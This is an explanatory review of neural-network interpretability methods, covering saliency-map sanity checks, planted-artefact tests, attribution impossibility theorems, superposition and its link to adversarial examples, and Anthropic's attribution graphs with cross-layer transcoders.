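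But a map shows a location, which can contain many properties. If the wheel is bright, the network may be using its round outline, its dark rubber or its metal spokes. Covering the wheel doesn't show which, because the grey square removes all three at once. The researcher has to change one property at a time, for example by recolouring the tyre, and the map doesn't show which to try. Very fine detail can also be misleading. Bau doubts that the dark pixels between bright ones in a speckled gradient map are unimportant, since both probably belong to the same shape.

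### Randomising the network

An edge detector can outline the object in a picture without using the network, so a saliency map that outlines the object may look convincing even if it doesn't depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this dependence in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, working back from the output towards the input, and recomputed the maps at each stage. For Inception v3, a classifier of everyday photographs, this took 17 stages.

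Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the network's learned weights were replaced with random ones, but guided backpropagation maps stayed the same even when every weight was random. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient method that sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the way back from the output. It had become popular because its maps were crisp.

With gradient times input and integrated gradients, a bird was still visible in the maps after several stages, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the signs were scrambled, and the rank correlation of the signed scores with the original map fell to about zero almost immediately. Both methods multiply by the input, or by its difference from the baseline. In pictures of handwritten digits, the background is zero, so every background pixel scores zero whatever the weights are, and the digit's shape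 stays visible.

In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned nothing about how digits relate to their correct labels. Its gradient maps differed substantially from those of a properly trained network, while guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit.

Critics have questioned both the test images and the scoring. Yona and Greenfeld point out that the images usually contain one centred object. Even a random network may respond mainly to that object, so similar maps from trained and random networks could result from the choice of images rather than a fault in the method. They trained a network to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. On complete digits, its guided backpropagation map was clearly different from a random network's. The method also passed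 the test on the espresso and similar pairs. These are visual comparisons of a few examples, but they show that guided backpropagation can depend on the network.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that another kind of test ranks the methods differently from randomization checks. They took 1,000 photographs and replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each with blurred copies. The class score fell much further when they used guided backpropagation to choose the patches than when they used the gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients.

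Binder and colleagues explain the conflict in two ways. First, randomisation tests favour noisy maps, such as those based on gradients in deep ReLU networks, because two unrelated noisy maps look as different as possible. Second, a good map should stay partly the same when the later layers are randomised, because the earlier layers are intact and strong activations there continue to dominate. Suppose that one group of neurons is ten times as active as another of the same size, and the next layer has random weights. By their formula, if the stronger group's contribution is positive, the weaker group's exceeds it only about 3% of the time. Connections that skip layers can also preserve some of the original output. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a network with such connections, its class scores remained correlated with the original ones, so its maps could be expected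 to stay similar too.

Binder and colleagues still agree that a map should change when the network's behaviour changes. They recommend using randomisation as a pass-or-fail test, not to rank the methods that pass. This seems right, since pure noise would also pass, and it applies even to methods designed for the test, such as the modified gradient times input in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019). Researchers continue to use the test this way, for instance on a newer type of image classifier in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

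The criticisms are not a full defence of guided backpropagation. The argument about intact early layers is weakest at the final stage, when no trained layer is left. Whatever the reason for the similarity, someone looking at one of these maps for Inception v3 couldn't tell whether the network had been trained.

### Planting an artefact

A more direct test is to train a network on data where the evidence it must use is known in advance. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) did this in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, using photographs of two similar bird species. They assigned the labels "positive" and "negative" at random, so nothing about the birds predicted the label. They altered part of every positive photograph by blurring it, changing its brightness or hue, or adding noise or a watermark. A network can do well on new photographs only by using the altered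 region.

They trained 100 networks, of which 70% reached over 95% accuracy. For these, they measured how much of each map fell on the region:

share = (sum of |sᵢ| over the region) / (sum of |sᵢ| over the whole image)

where sᵢ is the score of pixel i. The share should be close to 100%. They tested the gradient, Grad-CAM, SHAP and two other methods. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, and LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies.

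None of them consistently came close. SHAP did best, with an average share of 69% when the region covered 40% of the image. A random map would score 40%, so SHAP gave about 3.3 times as much attribution per pixel inside the region as outside it. Its success depended strongly on the type of alteration.

This measure penalises noisy maps, because small errors add up over a large area. Suppose the region covers 10% of an image, every pixel in it scores 5, and every other pixel scores +1 or −1 at random. The share is only 36%, although anyone looking at the map would notice the region immediately. A low share therefore doesn't prove that a person would miss the artefact. Another result is harder to dismiss. As a network becomes more accurate during training, it must rely more on the artefact, so the share should rise, but it rose clearly only for SHAP on watermarks.

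Saliency maps were often better at finding a watermark than at showing that its absence mattered. If a network labels a photograph "negative" because a corner has no watermark, the correct map would highlight that corner. Zhou and colleagues suggest that methods such as LIME miss such corners because covering part of an image can hide a watermark but is unlikely to create one.

Zhou and colleagues ran a similar experiment on beer reviews, changing every article to "the" in reviews with one label and to "a" in reviews with the other. The networks were over 97% accurate, so they must have used the articles. But their attention weights, which people sometimes read as a saliency map, gave articles an average of 10.3% of the total, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing a method before any real analysis by training a network that has to use a known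 feature and checking whether the method finds it.

### What complete attributions can't settle

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studied a different use of attributions, predicting what would happen if one feature changed. For example, a rejected loan applicant may want to know whether a higher credit score would help.

A network with one input shows the difficulty. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual input 1, and compare two networks:

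- Network A computes f = x.
- Network B computes f = 1.5x up to x = 0.8, and f = 2 − x after that.

Networks A and B both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires an attribution of 1 in both cases. But raising x slightly above 1 raises the output of network A and lowers the output of network B. The user therefore can't determine from the attribution alone whether raising x will raise or lower the output.

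Their main theorem extends this to many inputs under three conditions:

1. The method is complete and linear. "Linear" means that if f is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP qualify.
2. The baseline includes values outside the range of changes the user is asking about.
3. The possible networks are varied enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple, piecewise linear behaviour outside it.

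A user may want to tell two behaviours apart, such as rising and falling, by applying a rule to the attribution. For each behaviour, the rule has a worst-case success rate, which is the lowest rate at which it is right across all networks with that behaviour. By the theorem, these two rates add up to at most 1 for any rule and any two behaviours, so no rule has a higher total than a coin toss.

The theorem is about the worst case for complete and linear methods. Sarpong and Commey describe it too broadly, as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. If the network is known to be linear, attributions work. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that one can always tell from the plain gradient whether the output is sensitive to a feature, provided the changes are small enough. Integrated gradients also remain valid for what they compute, which is a division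 of the difference from a baseline.

We can also answer the question directly by running the network repeatedly. With ten features and a limit on how steep the function can be, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect at least 90% of the cases where a 5% change in the features moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms.

The worst case might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They changed single features by up to 10% of their range and checked whether attributions predicted the direction or size of the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients were near chance in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. The image result is weak evidence about whether these methods find the right region, because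 the researchers changed single pixels, which seldom matter much.

### Maps for language models

Researchers still regularly use the same methods. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), for example, compares a new method with gradient times input, LIME, occlusion and other methods on six language models. In text, the inputs are tokens or sentences, and the usual test deletes the highest-scoring ones and measures how much less likely the original answer becomes.

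Deletion tests also have problems. Zhou and colleagues note that if either of two inputs is enough for the prediction, whichever one the tester deletes first appears useless, as with fur and ears above. Language models can also answer from memory. If the tester deletes the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" from the input, the model will still name the capital correctly. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) found that such memory limited the measured effect of deletion for every method it tested.

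Tests of attribution methods can also score them unfairly. One common test keeps each part of the input with a probability that depends on its attribution score, so it keeps more text for a method that gives high scores to everything, and the method looks better for that reason alone. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects this by keeping the same expected amount of text for every method.

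*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for a faithful attribution: it must predict what happens when someone changes the input, and training must have prepared the model for inputs changed in that way. Gradients fail the first condition because they describe much smaller changes than the ones people care about. Occlusion and similar methods fail the second because the model has usually never seen text with parts missing. Including masked text in training fixes the second problem, but that doesn't help anyone who wants to explain an existing model.

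When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the answer depends partly on that reasoning, so a different kind of map is needed. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces influence back through the reasoning text to the prompt. Its graphs connect pieces of text, not features inside the network. On two question-answering datasets, with Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, tracing beat direct attribution in all 40 deletion tests, by 11% on average. This shows that ignoring the reasoning text loses information, but not that the maps produced by tracing are accurate.

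Researchers can also attribute an output to features inside the model rather than to input words. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) applied SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input to the features of sparse autoencoders, then compared the scores with the effects of removing or strengthening a feature. Scores for individual examples predicted the direction of a feature's effect better than scores averaged over many examples. Their apparent advantage in ranking features by importance came from information about which features were active on each example.

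In a separate test, Xie and Al-Moubayed used pairs of texts that differed only in a known expression of sentiment. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the attributions scored 0.792 at locating added sentiment and 0.520 at locating removed sentiment. Zhou and colleagues found a similar weakness with missing watermarks. The formula for gradient times input explains why that method has this weakness. An inactive feature has the value zero, so its score is zero however much the output would change if it were active. A researcher has to switch a missing feature on and run the model again to find out whether it matters.

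## What saliency maps hide about superposition

A saliency map can overlook an absent feature that matters. Superposition can also cause the map to give a large score to a feature that has no proper role in an output, because the feature's direction overlaps with the direction used to compute that output.

### Maps of the fur output

In the four-feature network, fur and window share the first axis, and the fur output is ReLU(fur − window). Suppose earlier layers have measured the four features, so a saliency map has one score for each. The table gives two kinds of map for four inputs, with scores in the order fur, ears, window, door.

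| Input | Fur output | Gradient | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|
| fur 1 | 1 | (1, 0, −1, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| window 1 | 0 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| fur 1, window 0.4 | 0.6 | (1, 0, −1, 0) | (1, 0, −0.4, 0) |
| fur 0.6 | 0.6 | (1, 0, −1, 0) | (0.6, 0, 0, 0) |

In the first row, the gradient for window is as large as the gradient for fur. The correct output is the amount of fur, and window lowers the network's output only because the two features share an axis. Someone who saw only this map could reasonably conclude that the network has learned to count windows as evidence against fur. Gradient times input doesn't show the overlap, because the window value is zero.

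No saliency map over these four inputs can show whether the −1 is a learned rule. A second network could have a separate dimension for each feature but a fur measurement that also responds to curtains. If it corrected this error by subtracting the window value, its output would also be ReLU(fur − window), and every gradient, occlusion and SHAP score would match the first network's. The subtraction makes the second network more accurate and the first less accurate, but a researcher can only discover this by comparing the outputs with the true amounts of fur. The window output offers a hint. In the first network, fur lowers it by the same amount because WᵀW is symmetric, whereas a learned correction need not work in both directions.

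In the second row, the window pushes the readout down to −1, where the ReLU's output and slope are both 0, so both maps are zero. If the picture also had 0.4 of fur, the readout would be −0.6 and both maps would still be zero, even though the window is the only reason the output is zero. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline would also be zero, since the readout is negative all the way from the baseline to the picture. Occlusion does detect the window's effect, because removing the window raises the output to 0.4. SHAP gives fur 0.2 and window −0.2, since fur adds 0.4 to the output if it is added before the window and nothing if it is added after.

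The last two inputs produce the same hidden state, h = (0.6, 0). Gradient times input differs between them if the researcher computes it from the four measurements, where the window gets −0.4. From h onwards, every activation and gradient is the same for both inputs, so any map computed from that layer is identical for full fur with a window and moderate fur alone. The same limit applies to Grad-CAM, which works from one late layer.

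### The direction that reads a feature and the direction that carries it

When a feature's value changes, h moves along the direction that carries the feature. The weights the network uses to recover that value form the reading direction. The two directions are the same in the four-feature network, but in general they differ, and a gradient map shows only the reading direction.

Neuroscientists met this problem when they trained linear classifiers on brain recordings and interpreted the weights. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, imagine two sensors. The first picks up a brain signal mixed with the heartbeat, and the second picks up only the heartbeat. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, use the same arithmetic to test saliency maps. If y is the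 signal and ε is the unwanted part, which they call the distractor, the measurements are

x₁ = y + ε

x₂ = ε

The best weights are (1, −1), because x₁ − x₂ = y. The signal lies only along (1, 0), so the second sensor contains none of it. That sensor still gets half of the total weight because it is useful for cancelling the heartbeat.

In a second, more extreme example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes differ by 3 units on the first sensor and not at all on the second, but the noise on the two sensors is negatively correlated. The best linear classifier uses x₁ + 2x₂, which gives twice as much weight to the sensor that carries no information about the class. Adding 2x₂ leaves the difference between the classes at 3 and reduces the noise variance from 1.02 to 0.42. The classifier's output has a correlation of 0.92 with the correct label, compared with 0.83 for the first sensor alone and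 0.04 for the second. Even the sign of a weight does not indicate whether a sensor's activity rises or falls with the signal. Haufe and colleagues point out that a surgeon who relied on such weights might cut the wrong part of the brain.

They also show how to recover the carrying direction. For a single output, it is proportional to the covariance of each measurement with that output. In both examples this gives (1, 0), which correctly excludes the second sensor.

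The gradient of a linear model is its list of weights, so the gradient map for the heartbeat example is (1, −1) on every input. Guided backpropagation gives the same map for a linear model. Gradient times input doesn't remove the distractor either. With y = 1 and ε = 3, the measurements are (4, 3) and the scores are (4, −3), which add up to the correct output, 1, but most of each score comes from the heartbeat. Kindermans and colleagues argue that leftover distractor contributions like these make gradient-times-input maps look noisy. In the image classifier VGG16, they found that directions learned from data captured more of the information in each neuron's input than the neuron's own weights did. This suggests that the weights in real networks are also shaped largely by the need to cancel distractors.

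An overlapping feature acts as a distractor. In the earlier example, "December" has the direction (1, 0) and "Christmas" has (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting the part due to "Christmas", as before, means reading "December" with the weights (1, −0.75). A saliency map over the two neurons would show the second neuron as evidence against "December", although "December" doesn't use it.

Confusing the two directions also matters when researchers intervene on a network. Moving h by (1, 0) adds one unit of "December" and nothing else, while moving it by (1, −0.75) adds about 1.56 units of "December" and removes about 0.94 units of "Christmas".

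Converting weights into a carrying direction is less reliable when features are correlated. If "December" and "Christmas" vary by the same amount and have a correlation of 0.5, the covariance method returns a direction proportional to (1.3, 0.4), which mixes in some "Christmas". If "Christmas" has the same value in every selected passage, the method returns (1, 0) again, so the direction it returns depends on the neighbourhood. A reading direction can also cancel only a limited number of features. In m dimensions, it can in general be at right angles to at most m − 1 others, so a layer that stores far more features than that must leave some interference for its ReLUs to remove.

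### Why gradient maps are noisy

Sparsity limits the interference in a readout but not in the readout's gradient. The gradient with respect to all the stored features is one row of WᵀW, with a 1 for the feature itself and its overlap with each of the others. In the earlier example of 100,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions, the squared overlaps added up to about 100, so the interference part of the gradient is about ten times as long as the part for the feature itself. Yet interference from ten active features typically changed the readout by only 0.1. The gradient has more interference because it includes the effect each absent feature would have if it appeared.

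Some interference never reaches a pixel saliency map. If an earlier ReLU holds a feature at zero, its slope is also zero, so the gradient can't pass through it to the pixels. Interference enters the map through features that are at least weakly active, including ones irrelevant to the output.

*Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2019) proposed that irrelevant active features cause the noise. Other researchers had suggested that the speckles matter to the network, that gradients jump as ReLUs switch, or that important features have small gradients because the score has saturated. To test whether the speckles matter, Kim and colleagues filled the top left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with a square of random pixels. The square contained no information about the label, and the trained network's accuracy hardly changed, but its gradient maps were still clearly nonzero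 in that corner.

This shows that a gradient map can highlight pixels that are useless for the task. Kim and colleagues warn that it doesn't show that all noise comes from irrelevant features. They don't discuss superposition, and the result doesn't show that it is involved. Their networks apply the same filters at every position in an image, so the random square would activate some filters even if no two features overlapped.

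They also compared the object in each photograph with its background. Setting hidden activations to zero on the object lowered the correct class's lead much more than doing so on the background. But the network seemed to pass on activations from both regions about equally often. They based this second observation on inspecting images and left measuring it to future work.

Their remedy, rectified gradient, multiplies each neuron's activation by its gradient on the way back from the output and stops wherever the product is below a threshold. To test it, they ranked the pixels of CIFAR-10 images, replaced some of them with a constant value, and retrained the network. Accuracy should fall quickly when they replace the highest-ranked pixels and slowly when they replace the lowest-ranked ones. In the table, a lower score is better for both tests.

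| Ranking method | Replacing the highest-ranked pixels | Replacing the lowest-ranked pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Rectified gradient | 0.539 | 0.338 |
| Gradient times input | 0.541 | 0.418 |
| Gradient | 0.557 | 0.446 |
| Random ranking | 0.556 | 0.444 |

The plain gradient was no better than a random ranking on either test. Rectified gradient was much better at identifying pixels the network could do without, but only slightly better than gradient times input at identifying the most important ones.

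Removing noise from a saliency map can also remove real effects. With fur = 1 and window = 0.4, rectified gradient keeps the score of 1 for fur but drops the −0.4 for window, because it discards negative contributions. The map looks cleaner, but it no longer shows that window lowered the output from 1 to 0.6.

### Useful inhibition and interference

Negative scores are not always a result of superposition. A network may need one feature to lower another's readout, which is called inhibition, to avoid mistakes. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (Hamblin, Saha and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a banana detector that must not respond to a duck's yellow bill.

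Hamblin and colleagues look for "maximally tense" images, which strongly excite and inhibit a detector at once. They multiply each activation in an earlier layer by its gradient, then add up the positive and negative products separately. An image is tense if both totals are large, and the detector would respond to it by mistake without the inhibition. Searching for the images with the most negative readouts doesn't work well, because the ReLU turns all negative readouts into zero, and in late layers those images often have no recognisable connection to the feature.

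Superposition can produce the same pattern. If a passage contains only "Christmas", then h = (0.6, 0.8), and the "December" readout, with weights (1, −0.75), is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. The first neuron excites the readout and the second inhibits it by the same amount, so the passage seems to contain evidence both for and against "December" when it contains neither.

Hamblin and colleagues confirmed this by training small networks to compute the absolute values of six independent inputs, which takes 12 hidden neurons to do exactly. With 12 neurons, each input affected only its own output. With 10, 8 or 6, inputs also excited and inhibited unrelated outputs, but these effects mostly cancelled, so the networks still gave roughly correct answers.

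Hamblin and colleagues compared this with a task that does need inhibition. The XOR function is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is on. A network can compute it by detecting whether at least one input is on and subtracting a signal for both being on. When both are on, the excitation and inhibition cancel, giving the correct output of 0. In a network with enough neurons, only this inhibition appeared. When they reduced the number of neurons, the same pattern also appeared between unrelated inputs and outputs. They could separate the two kinds of inhibition only because they already knew which inputs each output should depend on.

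For the image classifier InceptionV1, where nobody knows this in advance, they looked for an indirect sign. Interference from an overlapping feature should affect many detectors at once, so the same images should be tense for all of them. They chose 20 units from each layer, found a set of images for each unit, and divided the number of distinct images by the total. With ten images per unit, this score would be 1 if all 200 were different and 0.05 if every unit had the same ten. For the images that activated each unit most strongly, the score was close to 1 in every layer. For tense images, it fell substantially in the deeper layers, as they had predicted.

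This is consistent with superposition but doesn't establish it, because an image that produces large activations throughout a layer will produce large positive and negative products for many units even if no features overlap. The toy networks give a clearer result. A researcher who doesn't know the features can't tell from excitation and inhibition alone whether the inhibition is useful.

### Mixed channels in images of cells

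Park, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images*, argue that superposition makes Grad-CAM maps unreliable. They trained an image classifier on more than 100,000 images of neurons grown from the cells of healthy people and people with Parkinson's disease. A linear classifier on its activations distinguished healthy cells from cells with one of three disease mutations with 90.3% accuracy. Individual channels responded to several cell structures, such as mitochondria and lysosomes, so they conclude that a high activation in such a channel can't be attributed to one structure.

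In their main text, they argue this from the mixed channels and don't test Grad-CAM on images where the correct answer is known. Mixed channels aren't enough to make Grad-CAM fail, because it combines all the channels in a layer. Suppose one channel responds equally to mitochondria and lysosomes, another responds only to lysosomes, and the class score is the average of the first minus the average of the second. Grad-CAM subtracts the second channel from the first, and the resulting map correctly shows only mitochondria. The first channel is polysemantic, but the two structures still have separate directions, so there is no superposition.

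If the layer has only the mixed channel, the map highlights both mitochondria and lysosomes. This is also correct in one sense, because lysosomes do raise the score. But the map can't show whether the network uses lysosomes as evidence or merely fails to separate the two.

Park and colleagues show that a sparse autoencoder gives maps that are easier to interpret, some of which isolate single structures such as the envelope of the cell nucleus. They obtained these maps with a strong sparsity penalty, and the autoencoder then left 72% of the variance in the activations unexplained, although a linear classifier on its features still reached 88.2% accuracy. The clearer maps therefore describe only part of what the layer contains.

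They also argue that superposition makes a network's outputs steeper, so a small change in the input can change the output more. Many attribution methods assume that the gradient stays roughly constant around an input, which is a less safe assumption in a steep network. Steepness also makes a network easier to attack.

### The same numbers describe an attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to cause a large error. If we measure the size of a change by its Euclidean length, the small input change that most affects an output is along that output's gradient. In a network without superposition, the gradient of the fur output is (1, 0, 0, 0), so a change of size 0.1 can lower the output by at most 0.1. In the four-feature network, the gradient is (1, 0, −1, 0). An attacker can lower fur by 0.071 and raise window by 0.071, which is also a change of size 0.1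 but lowers the fur output by 0.141.

The effect grows with the number of features per dimension. With the 100,000 random directions, a row of WᵀW has a length of about 10, so a change of size 0.1 could alter the readout by about 1, as much as removing the feature would, even though no single feature needs to change much. An attacker can therefore use the same overlaps that make a gradient map noisy.

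Elhage and colleagues tested this connection in their toy networks, allowing attacks up to a tenth of the average size of an input. They first searched for attacks by following the gradient, but when features were very sparse, the ReLUs were off 99% of the time and there was usually no gradient to follow. The gradient map at window = 1 is blank for the same reason. Elhage and colleagues instead calculated the best attack on each feature directly from its row of WᵀW, and used whichever attack did the most damage. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely followed the number of features per dimension.

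They also tried the reverse, training networks on attacked inputs to see whether this reduced superposition. It did, but eliminating superposition required attacks 80% as large as the input, which they considered unreasonably large.

These results show that superposition can cause vulnerability in a network whose features are known. Elhage and colleagues hesitate to say how much it contributes in practice, since adversarial examples have good explanations that don't involve superposition. But they note that it would explain several known patterns. If robust networks have to give up superposition, they will represent fewer features and perform worse, but they may be easier to interpret. Attacks may also transfer between networks if correlations in the data lead those networks to arrange their features in similar ways. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*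 later proposed interference as a mechanism for attacks, and *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* considers the effect of robustness on superposition.

### Attribution to features instead of pixels

One response to these problems is to assign scores to features the network has learned instead of to pixels or neurons. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) made an early case for this. A single pixel means little without its neighbours, its value changes with the brightness of the photograph, and it is much lower-level than a concept such as "labrador retriever". It is more informative to ask how much detecting a floppy ear at a certain position contributed to that label.

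Hamblin and colleagues provide some support for working with hidden layers. In several image classifiers, they summed gradient times activation over a whole layer and compared the total with the class score. The correlation was almost perfect for most hidden layers but much lower for pixels. This simple attribution method is therefore more reliable when it starts closer to the output.

The remaining difficulty is choosing the features. Adding up the scores over all the channels at one position shows where the evidence is but not what it is. Adding them up over all the positions in one channel loses the location. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* therefore groups positions and channels that are active together in one image. This gives a short list of parts, but a researcher has to find new groups for each image. The paper also takes its examples from GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) because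 that network's neurons seem unusually easy to interpret.

Dictionary learning avoids this problem because researchers can reuse its features across inputs. Park and colleagues suggest applying existing attribution methods to the features of a sparse autoencoder. Hamblin and colleagues expect that a clear account of inhibition in deep layers will need such features.

Even a dictionary with separate entries for fur and window can't recover information that the layer has lost, such as whether a window cancelled some of the fur when h = (0.6, 0). To see the cancellation, a researcher has to trace the fur output back to an earlier layer where the two features are still separate. Window gets its score of −0.4 there, but the score is the same whether it comes from a useful rule or from interference.

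## Attribution graphs: tracing one prompt through learned features

Attribution graphs trace a language model's output back to earlier layers, where features that later cancel each other may still be separate. Each graph covers one prompt and shows which dictionary features were active and how much each contributed to later features and to the next word. Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic describe the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025).

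### Replacing the MLPs

The MLP in each layer is hard to trace through. Its neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and each applies a nonlinear function, so one feature's effect on the next depends on everything else that is active. A transcoder avoids this problem because it is trained to predict the MLP's output directly from its input, using a few active features at a time. A sparse autoencoder describes what the network represents at one place, but not what the next MLP does with it.

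Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion weights in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), and found the transcoders at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as sparse autoencoders. In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024), Ge and colleagues also used transcoders to draw graphs of features for a given input.

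Ameisen and colleagues extended the idea to a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of the MLP in that layer and in every later one. If x is the residual stream at a layer, the activations of that layer's features are

a = JumpReLU(W_enc x)

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The predicted output of an MLP is a sum over the active features in its layer and earlier ones. Each feature contributes its direction for that MLP's layer, multiplied by its activation. Training reduces the error of these predictions and penalises active features.

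Letting each feature write to many layers makes the graphs shorter, because a network often strengthens the same information several times in a row. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven features that all meant "Copenhagen". The cross-layer transcoder replaced this chain with features in layer 1 alone.

The largest dictionary for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token and an error of about 21.7%.

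If we swap every MLP for the dictionary's predictions, we get a replacement model that runs on its own. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were harder than average, since Ameisen and colleagues kept only those that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Even so, the replacement is a poor substitute for the original. Its errors build up because small errors in early layers change the input to later ones.

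### Making the replacement exact on one prompt

To explain a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues make two adjustments:

1. They record the difference between each MLP's real output and the dictionary's prediction, and add it back as a constant called an error term.
2. They fix the attention patterns and the normalising divisors at their values on that prompt, as Golden did for his frozen maps.

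The result is a local replacement model, whose activations and output match the original's exactly. This match holds by construction, so it is not evidence of the dictionary's quality. Even a dictionary with no active features would match, because the error terms would supply everything. It is more useful to measure how much of the computation goes through features.

The graph has a node for each active feature at each token, each input token, each error term and each likely output. The edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

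A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t)

Here aₛ is the source's activation, and w(s→t) is the increase in the target's input per unit of that activation. To find w, we carry each direction that s writes forward through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads, take its dot product with the direction that t reads, and add the results over the layers between s and t. The weight w covers only direct effects, because an effect that passes through a third feature appears in the graph as two edges.

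Suppose an early layer has separate features for fur and window, with activations of 1 and 0.4, and a later feature whose input is fur minus window. The edge from fur is 1 × 1 = 1 and the edge from window is 0.4 × (−1) = −0.4, which add up to the later feature's input, 0.6. The graph shows the window's effect, which a map computed from the later layer would miss.

Each edge is an activation multiplied by a gradient, the same formula as gradient times input. The graph improves on a saliency map by assigning credit to features instead of pixels. A pixel score shows a researcher where to look, but they can also examine a feature on other texts and follow its effects through intermediate steps. Because the source of an edge has to be active, the graph leaves out the many interference weights between features that never occur together.

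The graph is still local. The features are the same for every prompt, but the error terms, attention patterns, divisors and choice of which features to include all depend on this one. Ameisen and colleagues say that circuits research should aim for connections that hold globally, and that their own graphs fall short of this.

### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is to remove the less important ones. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge's weight and divide it by the total for all edges into the same target, so that each target's incoming shares add up to 1. They then multiply the shares along each path from a node to the output and add up the results for all the paths.

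For example, suppose an output gets 60% of its input from feature B and 40% from feature C. If feature A supplies half of B's input and a quarter of C's, its influence on the output is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.4. Because the shares are calculated from absolute values, two large effects that cancel both count as influential, even though together they change nothing.

By default, the method keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what is left. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. The cut-off is arbitrary. On one prompt about an acronym, the default kept 55 nodes and a looser setting kept 236. The completeness score, which measures the share of the important nodes' input that the graph accounts for, was 0.70 for the smaller graph and 0.87 for the larger.

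Researchers then group related features by hand into "supernodes". They might combine three features for the word "digital" in different contexts, if all that matters on this prompt is that the word starts with D.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model completes the sentence with "Austin". It might reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

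In the graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas". Features for "capital" activate a group that Lindsey and colleagues call "say a capital", which makes the names of capitals more likely. Both routes lead to features that promote "Austin". The model therefore seems to use "Texas" as an intermediate step, although the researchers also found a shortcut alongside it.

They tested this in the original model by setting each group of features to a negative multiple of its usual value. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but hardly affected "Texas". They then ran the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to find the California features. When they replaced the Texas features with the California ones on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

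The last result is the most convincing because the graph predicted a specific new answer. The method also avoids the main weakness of distributed alignment search, which selects a direction that changes the answer and can end up using a dormant pathway, because the dictionary's training did not reward features for controlling answers. But the interventions were often stronger than natural activity. Some made a feature's activation negative, which never happens in ordinary use, and features added from another prompt often needed values well above their usual ones.

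Some of the other results were nearly inevitable, because changing a feature changes what it writes, and the next feature in the graph is defined by what it reads. With attention fixed, the direct effect of one on the other follows from arithmetic. An experiment tests something new only when it measures an indirect effect, such as whether suppressing feature A changes feature C through feature B. Lindsey and colleagues consider effects on the model's actual output the most important evidence.

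Other tests have less clear results. For "36+59=", Ameisen and colleagues found one path for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. When they suppressed the features for a first number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The experiment supports separate paths for the last digit and the size, but it doesn't show exactly how the model combines them.

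### How reliable the graphs are

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is their own judgement, and their published examples all come from that quarter.

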